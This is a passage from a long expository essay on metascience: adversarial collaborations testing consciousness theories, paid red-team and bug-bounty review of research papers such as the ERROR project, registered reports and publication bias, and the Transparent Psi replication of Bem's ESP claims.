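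Proponents have to supply the probabilities themselves, and two supporters of the same theory may supply different numbers. The formula also assumes that either A or B is true, so a bad result for A raises belief in B even if both are wrong. The method's main benefit may be that proponents have to state their confidence before they see the data.

### The follow-up experiments

The INTREPID consortium, one of five adversarial collaborations on consciousness funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, is putting this scoring into practice. It compares IIT with neurorepresentationalism, which Cyriel Pennartz defends, and with a theory from Karl Friston's work on active inference, the idea that people act and direct their attention in order to reduce their uncertainty about the world. According to the version under test, what a person is conscious of cannot change without this kind of activity.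 *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review in which proponents of all three theories compared them.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments that bear most directly on Friston's theory. They use an illusion in which a still object seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants look towards where the object vanished and press a button when they see it again. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the researchers move the whole display, so that their eyes receive the same images as in the first condition. If the theory is right, the object should reappear sooner when participants move their eyes. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory.

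The other two camps predict either the same effect or none, with less confidence. Neither of their theories makes action necessary for a change in experience, so predictions from them depend on auxiliary assumptions. A positive result would therefore favour Friston's theory only modestly, whereas a negative one could seriously weaken it. Robinson and colleagues plan to balance this with other experiments that test the other theories more directly. They ask readers not to judge until all the results are in.

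All three camps have preregistered their predictions and their confidence in each. This matters because Friston is a leader of one camp and a co-inventor of the scoring method. The researchers were still collecting data when the protocol appeared in December 2025.

The Cogitate Consortium's second experiment, which uses a video game, should answer the workspace theorists' main objection. Shortly after a face or object flashes up, the game stops and the researchers ask whether the participant saw it, so they can compare images people saw with images they missed. Quanta Magazine reported in 2023 that the results would come the following year, but McQueen (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, still describes Cogitate as ongoing.

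A third project tests GNWT against IIT in macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to record from individual neurons, which the human study could not do. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light to switch it off in genetically modified mice. This addresses the gap in Boly's argument, because the researchers can then check whether information about an image or a sound survives elsewhere in the brain. The animals can't describe their experience, so the researchers assume that they consciously perceive clear stimuli.

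GNWT has changed since the human study. In the new protocol, Gibbons and colleagues write that the theory does not directly predict a burst at the end of a stimulus, because the burst should occur only if the participant is aware of the stimulus ending. They list it as a "weak theoretical commitment". In the human study, GNWT's proponents expected the brain to store an image silently between the two bursts. In the new protocol, they expect the workspace to maintain it actively for as long as the participant is conscious of it.

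This fits Dehaene's suggestion that minds wandered, and it gives GNWT's supporters a new prediction, as Lakatos required. But it could protect the theory from failure, because if prefrontal activity fades while the image is still there, a supporter can say the animal had stopped being aware of it. The revision will count as progress only if researchers can measure the animal's awareness independently.

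The researchers set a strict threshold for accepting that an effect exists, requiring a Bayes factor above 10. But a single result can meet both theories' criteria. Suppose that disrupting the prefrontal cortex makes a stimulus harder to decode from parietal areas, and that decoding from parietal and sensory areas still works better than chance. GNWT would pass because decoding accuracy changed, and IIT would pass because the information survived.

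### Is measurement the weak link?

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that this sort of overlap, more than vagueness in the theories, explains why the consciousness test challenged both theories without distinguishing between them. Supporters of different theories often make predictions about the same few things, mainly where and when the cortex responds. When theories share a prediction, as GNWT and some higher-order theories do, its failure counts against all of them and its success does not help choose between them.

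Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an observer gives theories A, B and C a one-third chance each, then sees a result that had a 90% chance under A, 90% under C and 30% under B. The probability of B falls to about 14%, and A and C each rise to about 43%. No number of results that are equally likely under A and C could separate the two.

To find out how common the problem is, the reviewers coded 12 theories for whether their supporters had made predictions about ten measurable quantities. Of the ten theories about how a person becomes conscious of something at a particular moment, the reviewers found an explicit prediction about activity in the cortex for six and inferred one for three more. Few theories had predictions about, for example, conflict between possible actions. The experiments were similarly narrow. Of 45 that the reviewers classed as addressing a theory, 32 used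 emotionally neutral images, and none used emotionally charged material.

The reviewers chose the theories and studies themselves, and some of the ten quantities come from a theory that they are developing, so the counts show a pattern only in their sample, not in the whole field. They also acknowledge that measuring something new cannot favour any theory if no theory's supporters have said what to expect. They found clearly opposed predictions on only one quantity, whether consciousness plays a part in conflicts within the body's automatic functions, and they had inferred one side's position from its writings. Those predictions cannot be tested yet, because nobody has a validated way to tell whether people are conscious of signals from inside their bodies without asking them.

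Olivia Carter, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, has a more basic objection. She thinks GNWT and IIT are about different things, since IIT's supporters want to explain what an experience is like and GNWT's are more interested in attention and working memory. If she is right, better measurements will not decide between them. Jakob Hohwy, who works on INTREPID, answers that researchers still disagree about the definition of consciousness and will work out such questions by running joint tests like these.

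## Paying critics to find errors: red-team review

In the income study, outsiders such as Ruben Arslan questioned the $100,000 threshold that both adversaries had accepted, but only after the joint article was published. A red-team review recruits outsiders to look for errors, and can do so before publication.

### From war games to bug bounties

Red teams began in the armed forces. A red team attacks something and a blue team defends it, according to *Red Teams*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open science. Governments and technology companies now use red teams to test their own plans and computer security.

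Many software companies also run bug bounties, which pay outside hackers for reporting weaknesses. When a red team finds nothing, that is some evidence that the work is sound, because its members agreed to look. A bounty is open to anyone, so a lack of reports may mean only that nobody looked.

Arslan put half of a fellowship grant into paying people who found errors in his research. He had corrected a published paper twice after someone reanalysed the data and found mistakes in his code. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he explains that an anonymous form for reporting errors had brought him only one submission, which led to a published correction. By 2020 the bounty had turned up only small errors.

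That year Daniël Lakens, a psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argued in *Nature* that scientists should recruit red teams. Cursor, his university's magazine, summarises the argument in *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan*. Peer reviewers usually see a study once it is finished, when it is too late to fix a bad design. Journals had also just retracted several coronavirus papers that reviewers had approved. Lakens wanted researchers to invite outside critics at each stage of a project and perhaps pay them for each error they found. In a passage that Slashdot reproduces, he also wanted these critics to "challenge dominant assumptions". An error in a calculation is easy to confirm, but a field may disagree about whether an assumption is wrong.

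### The Red Team Challenge

That May, Lakens and his colleagues tested the idea. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) described the test in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. The psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript they were ready to submit, because following a project from the start would have taken too long. The manuscript was about whether smiling makes people happier because of the smile itself or because someone has told them it will.

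Twenty-two people answered a call for critics, from established scientists to a student in Brazil. The organisers drew five at random, with one each for emotion research, study design, statistics and code reproducibility, plus a "wildcard". The five had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code.

Each critic received $200, whatever they found. The announcement, which the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on his blog, Statistical Modeling, as *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, also promised $100 to charity for every new critical problem, up to $2,000. Arslan, the arbiter, said that a colleague had picked him because he had been sceptical of the colleague's research plans at a conference. He examined each report and the authors' response, then decided whether the issue was critical.

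The critics submitted 107 reports, in which Arslan found 18 distinct critical issues. A major issue, which might invalidate a conclusion, earned $100 for charity. A minor issue earned $20 if it concerned the reproducibility of the code and $10 if the authors could resolve it easily. Five issues were major and the donations totaled $660, which implies that three minor issues earned $20 each and ten earned $10 each.

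Two of the major issues were unknown limitations of a key manipulation, the procedure meant to change what participants did or believed. Another was an inadequate power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs. The critics also found a misreported statistical test in the supplement and missing information about the sample. Lakens also told *Cursor* that the people who instructed participants knew the study's purpose, which can influence the result. An author can fix a misreported test by editing the text, but has to collect new data to fix a faulty procedure. Coles and his co-authors held the manuscript back and began another study.

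The stipends and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 per major error, not counting the time of Arslan and the authors. The critics averaged 12 hours each, so the stipend worked out to about $17 an hour. One reader of Gelman's blog had warned that a small fee might put off experts who would review a paper for free but charge far more as consultants. The challenge still had more than four volunteers for each place. In interviews, the critics said that the donations had not motivated them much and that they were happy to find problems for decent pay.

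Nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary peer reviewers, so the trial cannot show how many of the 18 issues they would have caught. It also involved only one paper, by authors who wanted criticism and conceded points readily. Lakens and Tiokhin firmly conclude only that a red-team review can be done. They note that the critics would have improved the study more if they had seen it before the experiment, as Lakens had originally proposed.

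Several of the organisers then founded a company, Red Team Market, to connect researchers with paid critics. Leo Tiokhin, who led the company, describes it in an interview by Hobma and Gaillard in *JOTE in Conversation*. The company discussed extra reviews of controversial papers with journals. Tiokhin also suggested auditing a random sample of what a journal publishes, arguing that even rare audits would make authors more careful. The company completed some projects and made a little money, but not enough to employ anyone even part-time. It stopped in 2022, when Tiokhin left academia for a consulting job and nobody could take over.

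### ERROR: a bounty on published papers

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, often cites a spreadsheet error to explain why science needs paid error-checkers. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that influenced European governments' decisions to cut spending. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation left out 5 of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but maintained their overall conclusion. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), Elson thinks science cannot rely on such coincidences to catch errors.

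In February 2024 Elson, Ian Hussey and Arslan launched Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), with 250,000 Swiss francs from the university for four years. They choose psychology papers from respected journals that researchers still cite, because errors in them can spread furthest. They then ask the authors for permission and for the data and code. Reviewers list the topics, statistical techniques and programming languages they know when they sign up, so that the team can match them to papers.

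A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on the severity of the errors found. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the top bonus ($2,835) is for a finding that leads the team to recommend retraction. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Excluding the cost of running the programme, a review therefore costs up to 1,500 francs if the paper has no errors and up to 3,750 if the team recommends retraction.

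The team acts as arbiter, as the University of Bern's *ERROR* page explains. It weighs the reviewer's report and the authors' response, decides how severe the errors are, and publishes its decision with both documents. The grade depends mainly on what happens to the paper's conclusions:

- Minor errors are small in scope and leave the core conclusions intact.
- Moderate errors affect many of the reported results, usually slightly, but not the core conclusions. The team recommends a correction.
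- A major error undermines a core conclusion. The team recommends at least a correction.

The journal's editor still decides whether to print a correction. The first review, in May 2024, concerned a 2018 article by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel about tasks that measure how well people hold back a response. Wessel and his reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, describe the process in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Poldrack checked a tenth of the earlier studies that Wessel had summarised and found some miscopied values, some overlooked studies and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study. The trainees found more mistakes but also made new ones, and Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error without either catching it. The editor decided that no correction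 was needed.

The most serious published finding concerns an article by Hehman and colleagues (2018), which concluded that US police killed disproportionately many Black people in regions where White residents showed more implicit racial prejudice and stereotyping. *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)* describes a fault the reviewer found in how the article measured disproportion. The measure was, in effect, Black people's share of those killed minus their share of the population.

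Subtracting the Black share of the population from the Black share of people killed by police does not remove the effect of population. Suppose that police are twice as likely to kill a Black resident as any other resident in two regions, one 2% Black and the other 30% Black. Black people would make up about 4% of those killed in the first region and 46% in the second. The difference is 2 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second, although the disparity in risk is the same. Anything that varies with the size of the Black population could then appear to predict police killings.

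When the reviewer used a model that better accounted for population, the link between racial prejudice and killings was no longer significant. There was still a link between killings and the stereotype that associates Black people with weapons. The team graded the error as major and recommended a correction.

A study of people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic received the middle grade. Researchers who run many significance tests expect some false positives, so they apply a stricter standard to each test. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* notes that Lades et al. said they had done this but had done it only in the supplement. Eleven of the 42 significant results in the main text did not meet the stricter standard. The main analysis also did not account for each participant answering the survey several times, but correcting this changed the significance of only one result.

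Reviews that find only minor errors can be useful too. The reviewer in *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* thought that some estimates of how well a computer model predicted romantic desire were too optimistic, but the conclusion held because the authors had also tested the model on a separate sample. In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer had to repair old code before reproducing the main results, and the authors then promised to publish working code and cleaned data.

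The programme is far behind its plan of about 100 reviews in four years. In July 2025, Elson reported in Statistical Modeling's *The ERROR project* that four reviews were complete and one had found a major error. Reports on at least six papers are now public. In *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk abstract, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say the two main goals are to find out how common each type of error is and whether paying people to find errors saves more than it costs.

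Six papers are too few to answer either question, and reviewing more papers chosen in the same way may not answer the first. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Authors who keep their data in order and are confident in their work are probably the most likely to agree, so the project may underestimate how common errors are.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Many are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, whose careers may suffer if they find fault with an established scientist, and a fee does not protect them from that. Hussey has begun teaching a course in error detection to train more reviewers.

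### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on group decisions suggest that a hired critic's objections may have less effect on listeners because someone asked for them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people told to argue against a group whatever they believe.

In the experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people and could read their arguments, all of which the experimenters had written beforehand. Two of the others always agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third also agreed in one condition and argued for high compensation in the others. Some participants believed this dissent was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments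 were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from whether they thought the dissenter meant them.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view and did not consider the case in new ways. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether this happened because participants did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some devil's advocates openly held the position they had been told to argue, some openly held the opposite one, and some did not reveal their view. The researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the kind who believed the argument.

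Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers, rather than students, whom they put into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start were better at resisting the tendency to look mainly for information that supported their preferred option than groups that used a devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

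The finding applies only partly to red teams. A critic paid to find errors doesn't have to argue for anything they disbelieve, and a miscopied number is wrong whatever the motive of the person who found it. The experiments also measured how listeners thought rather than how many faults the dissenter found. But authors may discount a broader objection, such as that the theory behind the study is mistaken, if they suspect the critic raised it to earn a fee. Flat stipends reduce that suspicion, and so does sending bonuses to charity, as the Red Team Challenge did. ERROR pays its bonuses to the reviewer, which invites more suspicion.

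For objections of this kind, an organiser should probably recruit someone who already doubts the finding. The Red Team Challenge sought critics with expertise rather than doubts, and the known sceptic in the project was the arbiter. But a sincere opponent may be less fair-minded than a neutral expert, so the team could include both.

### Objections to red teams

The most obvious complaint about paid critics is that they nitpick. Arslan, quoted in Statistical Modeling, said the challenge's reports included major problems and "some nitpicking too". The 107 reports yielded only 18 distinct critical issues, 13 of them minor. Both projects address this by grading errors and paying little for small ones. The grading depends on the arbiter's judgement, and the challenge's organisers admitted that "critical" is subjective, but the reports and replies are public, so readers can check it. Checking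 for minor errors also takes time, and the Bern team hopes to automate some of the work, which AI systems have begun to do.

A second reader of Gelman's blog complained that red teams let authors pick their own reviewers. An author who pays friends for gentle criticism would gain a seal of approval without learning anything. The challenge's random draw and outside arbiter prevented this. ERROR does not let authors nominate themselves or their reviewers. Its first review was less strict about this. Wessel had known Elson since college, and they discussed which of Wessel's papers to examine, but Elson recruited the reviewer.

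Another suspicion was that an author could plant errors and split the bounty with a friend. Arslan and Elson replied that it would make little sense to spoil a paper, wait years for it to become influential and then lose it for a few thousand francs. The organisers of the challenge paid critics in cash rather than co-authorship because a critic who stood to become an author would have a reason not to report a fatal error.

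The objection that published authors can refuse review is harder to answer. Nearly nine in ten of the papers ERROR selected had no author's consent by August 2024, and reviewers can't check code they don't have. Elson acknowledges that many highly cited papers will escape review. Refusal is not evidence of error, since some authors have lost their data and others cannot legally share them, but authors with the most to hide can also refuse.

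Critics can partly get round this by using published information. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe Audit Clinical Evidence, which checks the published results of medical trials. Its website reports 139 violations of research integrity in its first two audits. The flawed trials had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles, so the errors could have affected patient care. The auditors counted the violations themselves, and a violation does not necessarily change a trial's conclusion.

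Uninvited critics still need an editor to act. Hussey (2025), in *Error Report #3*, describes sending a journal his evidence of apparent errors in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that had 152 citations. The editor declined to open an integrity investigation but had his critique peer reviewed and published it. Funders could do more by requiring grant holders to keep their data and accept an error review. Researchers would then consent before anyone knew what a reviewer might find. Elson's team has already asked funders to pay for reviews of the research they support.

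The most dangerous misuse of red-team review is for a sponsor to stack the team to discredit sound work. A third reader of Gelman's blog described how this happens in organisations. When researchers reach a conclusion that their managers dislike, the managers appoint loyal people with impressive credentials to review it, and the reviewers judge it inadequate. The managers can then ignore the research and claim to be following the experts.

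Climate scientists feared something similar in 2017. The physicist Steven Koonin proposed in *The Wall Street Journal* that a red team criticise the major scientific assessments of climate change and a blue team answer. Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea and suggested televising the debate. He had already said he did not think carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming. Opponents pointed out that the assessments already went through several rounds of expert review, and that a staged contest would make a small minority look like half the field. The White House stopped the plan before any debate took place.

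Calls for red teams have continued since Pruitt's plan ended. Net Zero Watch's *It Is Time To Adopt A 'Red Team' Approach In Science* uses Lakens's article to call for red teams throughout publicly funded science. The group campaigns against climate policies, and on the same page it recommends an article claiming that red teams can save climate science from itself.

Koonin's proposal gave the blue team a right of reply, and criticism of climate science is unobjectionable in principle. Pruitt's version was untrustworthy because an official who had taken a side, and whose agency regulated emissions, would have organised the contest. A fairer version would need critics chosen by someone with no stake in the result, an arbiter both teams accept, and rules for grading errors, agreed by everyone beforehand. It would also have to publish the replies and review studies the sponsor likes in the same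 way.

Even then, a sponsor could misuse the results. Someone who wanted to embarrass Coles could truthfully have announced that critics had reported 107 problems with his study, though that number means little without the grades. A serious error in one study also doesn't overturn a consensus that rests on many independent measurements, as the consensus on climate change does. To overturn such a consensus, a red team would have to find a mistake that most of the studies share, or show that the measurements are less independent than they seem.

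## Registered reports: review before the results are known

The paid critics in the Red Team Challenge saw the study only after its authors had run the experiment. Reviewers of a registered report see the design before the experiment, when the authors can still change it. The journal also accepts or rejects the paper before anyone knows the result, so the authors can't improve their chances of publication by producing a more attractive one.

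### Two rounds of review

Chris Chambers, a researcher at Cardiff University, helped introduce the format. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains how it works.

At Stage 1 the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any preliminary data. Reviewers comment and the authors revise. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the finished article whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The authors then register the approved protocol in a repository and run the study.

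At Stage 2 the authors resubmit the protocol with the results and a discussion. They may include unplanned analyses if they label them as such. The reviewers check whether the authors followed the protocol and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions, but they may not reopen the argument about the theory, hypotheses or methods. The editor may not reject the article because of its results or because of a new concern about the method.

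A flaw that nobody notices until Stage 2 can therefore be published. But without the rule, a reviewer who disliked the result could nearly always find something wrong with the method, as Kahneman and Treisman did with each other's experiments.

### From parapsychology to mainstream journals

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research only on its procedures. The first journal to try something similar was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published research on claims of psychic ability. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace its policy to a 1974 lecture by Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht. He argued that an experimenter should write most of the article first and not begin the study until an editor had promised to publish it "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". Johnson then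 founded the journal with his colleague Sybo Schouten, and it stated this policy in every issue from 1976 to 1992.

Their version was looser than the modern one. It had no second review, and the journal seems not to have kept the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the authors followed them. But the journal published registered and ordinary articles side by side for about 17 years, which allowed Wiseman and colleagues to compare 25 registered articles with 35 ordinary ones. In the registered articles, 11 of 131 statistical tests (8.4%) gave a significant result, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary ones. If psychic ability does not exist, about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance, and 8.4% is not clearly higher in a sample this small.

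Researchers had chosen whether to register their studies, so the registered ones may have been better designed in other ways. Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial for this reason, but they found that neither the type of psychic ability tested nor the publication date explained the gap.

The journal published its last registered report in 1992–93, and few psychologists outside parapsychology had heard of the policy. In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that appeared to show people sensing future events. Critics blamed selective reporting and flexible analysis, and some pointed out that much of mainstream psychology had the same faults. The idea of registered reports returned in 2012, when the journals *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently proposed them. Both began to offer them in 2013.

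According to Chambers and Tzavella, 295 journals offered registered reports by 2021, but only 81 had published a completed one, for a total of 483. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) puts the number of journals offering the format at over 300. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* reports that *PLOS One*, which has offered the format since 2020, had published 62 such articles by August 2026. In a shorter period, the journal published 2,726 study protocols, which describe a plan without the results. Researchers are evidently willing to submit a plan for review, but few have used the format that ties the plan to a promise of publication.

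### Publication bias in numbers

If journals and authors favour positive results, registered reports should contain more null results than other articles. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, tested this in psychology by comparing all 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

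Many early registered reports were direct replications, in which researchers repeat an earlier experiment as closely as they can, often because they doubt it. The study's preprint, *An excess of positive results*, reports that excluding these replications raises the figure for registered reports to 50%, which still leaves a gap of 46 percentage points.

Suppose that 44% is the true rate at which psychologists' hypotheses find support, that journals publish every positive result, and that they publish a fraction *f* of the null results. The share of positive results in print is then:

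0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56 × *f*)

For this to equal 0.96, *f* must be about 0.033. In every 100 studies, all 44 positive results would then be published, but only about 2 of the 56 null results would be.

The file drawer need not be the whole explanation, because researchers can also turn a null result into a positive one. They may try several analyses until one is significant (p-hacking) or rewrite the hypothesis to fit the data (HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known"). The table shows how *f* changes if the true rate is 50%, or if researchers convert half of the null results in these ways.

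| Assumption | Positive results before journals select | Share of null results that must reach print to give 96% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate as in all registered reports | 44% | 3.3% |
| True rate as in registered reports that are not direct replications | 50% | 4.2% |
| True rate of 44%, and researchers turn half of the null results into positive ones | 72% | 10.7% |

Evidence from medicine suggests that unpublished null results are unlikely to be the whole cause. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published but only 48% of negative ones. If psychology had the same publication rates and 44% of its tested hypotheses found support, about 62% of its published hypotheses would find support. To reach 96%, psychologists would have to hide null results far more often than drug researchers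 do, turn many of them into positive results, or both.

### Riskier hypotheses, different authors

The calculation assumes that registered reports and standard articles test similar hypotheses. Chambers and Tzavella give two reasons why they might not. Authors who are sure of publication may choose riskier hypotheses, which fail more often. The format may also attract researchers who were already careful and whose standard articles would contain more null results than other people's.

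Riskier hypotheses could explain the low figure for registered reports but not the high figure for standard articles. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would miss it one time in five, so at most about 80% of honest tests would succeed. Many psychology studies are too small to have even that chance. Scheel and colleagues counted partly supported hypotheses as positive, which raises the figure somewhat, but articles with a 96% success rate can hardly be a full record of what psychologists tested.

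O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis at Cardiff, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a closer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields to two standard articles. The registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses, and they shared data and materials more often. The two groups of authors differed little in seniority or country, which weakens the second explanation but does not refute it, because seniority and country do not show how careful a researcher is.

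Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment in which 353 scientists rated published articles on 19 characteristics, with some signs of the format hidden. Registered reports scored clearly higher than other articles on rigour and overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity. The result held among raters who were neutral or sceptical about the format. If registered reports had involved much riskier ideas, one might expect raters to have found those ideas more novel.

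Psychologists also preregister some studies without a journal's promise to publish. In 193 pairs of similar studies, one preregistered this way and one not, the average share of positive results was 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others. Careful researchers presumably preregister more often, so carefulness alone does not seem to produce many published null results. The promise of publication probably matters more. However, the two percentages cover all of a study's hypotheses, so they are not directly comparable with those of Scheel and colleagues.

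Plain registration may work better when it is compulsory. Wiseman and colleagues cite a comparison of heart-disease trials before and after 2000, when an American rule made registration mandatory. The share reporting a significant effect fell from 57% to 8%.

The format works only if authors keep to their plans. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that changes after Stage 1 must be minor and need the editor's approval. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* says that deviations are also easier to spot than in an ordinary preregistered study, because reviewers assess both the plan and the finished article. Direct evidence on this point is thin. O'Mahony looked for rewritten hypotheses in 12 registered reports and 12 standard articles, and found signs of them only in the standard articles. She says the comparison needs replicating.

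Following a plan does not guarantee correct analysis either. Chambers and Tzavella report that outsiders could reproduce the results of only 57% of 35 psychology registered reports from the original data and code. That was better than the 31% in an earlier analysis of ordinary articles, but a paid reviewer could still find many errors.

The format very probably lets more null results into print, but its exact effect is uncertain. A 2025 review, *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, covered 105 studies of open science reforms and found only five randomised experiments. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing registered and ordinary articles by the same authors, and rating how plausible the hypotheses were.

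### What a dissenter gains

Journals are reluctant to print failed replications, so spending months testing an established finding is risky. In-principle acceptance removes this risk before the work begins, because the journal commits to publishing the result, even one that embarrasses its editors or regular authors.

Researchers without much standing use the format too. Chambers and Tzavella found that 77% of 141 Stage 1 submissions to four journals had a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher as first author. At *Cortex* the figure was 78%, compared with 67% for regular articles. Large samples and the wait for Stage 1 review may still deter researchers with little money. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes trials of a partnership in which a funder and a journal consider one proposal together, and a successful applicant gets both a grant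 and a promise of publication.

The dissenter must first get past Stage 1, however. The editors of an early set of registered reports in *Social Psychology* accepted 14 of 36 initial proposals, as they explain in *Registered Reports*. Reviewers at this stage cannot object to a result, but they can dislike the question. If most of them accept the consensus, they may see no reason to test it again, or may demand a sample the dissenter cannot afford.

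One variant, the accountable replication policy, deals with part of this problem. A journal that has published a finding commits to publishing every sound replication of it, whether or not the editors think the question is important. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, only *Royal Society Open Science* had adopted the complete policy. *Cortex* and another journal also offered verification reports, in which researchers reanalyse the original data and reviewers judge the plan without seeing the outcome. A critic could use a verification report to contest a published analysis without running an experiment.

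A registered report also does not commit the defenders of the consensus to anything. Its authors need not consult an opponent, and the reviewers answer to the editor. After a null result, the original researchers can say that the replicators used the wrong materials, trained their staff badly or wanted the effect to fail. They may be right, and the reviewers, who saw only a plan and a report, cannot tell whether the experimenters did what they describe. An adversarial collaboration gets the other side's agreement beforehand, and researchers can combine the two formats.

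### The Transparent Psi Project

The most thorough combination of these methods concerned Bem's claim to have found evidence of extrasensory perception (ESP). In his first experiment, people saw two curtains and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side only after they had guessed. When the hidden picture was erotic, they were right in 53.1% of 1,560 guesses, 48 more than expected by chance. Believers could point to other positive studies, and sceptics blamed biased methods and selective publication. Neither side was likely to trust a replication run by the other.

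In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) tried to design an ESP study that both sides would trust. They invited researchers who had taken part in the dispute to amend a draft protocol. Of the panel's 29 members, 15 supported the ESP interpretation and 14 opposed it, and Bem took part. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed, by criteria fixed in advance, that the method was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices. *Royal Society Open Science* then accepted the study as a registered report before any data collection. The protocol specified the conclusion to draw from each possible outcome, so nobody could soften the wording later.

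The team also tried to show that the experimenters had followed the protocol, which ordinary registered reports leave to trust.

- Every participant used software on one central server, and the data went straight to a public repository that recorded every change. Anyone could watch the results accumulate.
- Each experimenter had to submit a video of a practice session and repeat the training until the project's leaders approved it.
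- Three outside auditors examined the software, the data and the conduct of the sessions, and published their reports.

The researchers planned up to five analyses, the first after 37,836 guesses on erotic trials and the last after 136,080. Each analysis used four statistical tests. One estimated the true rate of correct guesses with a confidence interval, which had to lie entirely below 51% to count for chance, or entirely above 50% to count for ESP. The other three were Bayes factors, each with a different assumption about how strong ESP might be. For these, the data had to be more than 25 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The study would stop early only if all four tests supported the same hypothesis.

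In simulations, this plan gave the right answer more than 95% of the time if the true rate of correct guesses was 50% or 51%. It would wrongly support ESP in fewer than 1 in 5,000 studies. But if people really guessed correctly 50.2% of the time, the result would favor chance more often than not, missing the tiny effect.

Ten laboratories collected data between January 2020 and April 2022. The 2,115 participants guessed correctly on 49.89% of the 37,836 trials, about 40 fewer than half. All four tests favoured chance-level guessing at the first analysis, so the study stopped. The 99.75% confidence interval ran from 49.11% to 50.67%, well below Bem's 53.1%. The auditors reported no substantial threat to the study's integrity. Two of them worked at the University of Padua, which was also a study site, and Kekecs and colleagues disclose this as a possible conflict of interest.

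A believer could still dispute the result. Parapsychologists have proposed that an experimenter can affect the outcome of such a test, and most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, with a median score of 1.5 out of 36 on a scale of belief in the paranormal. However, the panel had discussed this effect during the design, and the experimenters who met the participants held more varied views. A believer could also object that the result covers only one of Bem's experiments. Kekecs and colleagues agree that no single replication can settle a whole literature. They chose this experiment because a meta-analysis had found that it had the largest effect of those Bem used.

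Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the agreed protocol in three further studies with 26,483 participants in total. They added controls such as a random number generator that guessed in place of a person. The first study also found no sign of ESP, but they noticed afterwards that people had done slightly worse than chance, at 49.48%. They predicted that this deficit would recur and tested the prediction on 127,000 new trials. It did recur, at 49.65%, and a rate at least that far from 50% would occur by chance in only about 1.3% of such studies. In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07% and the deficit did not appear.

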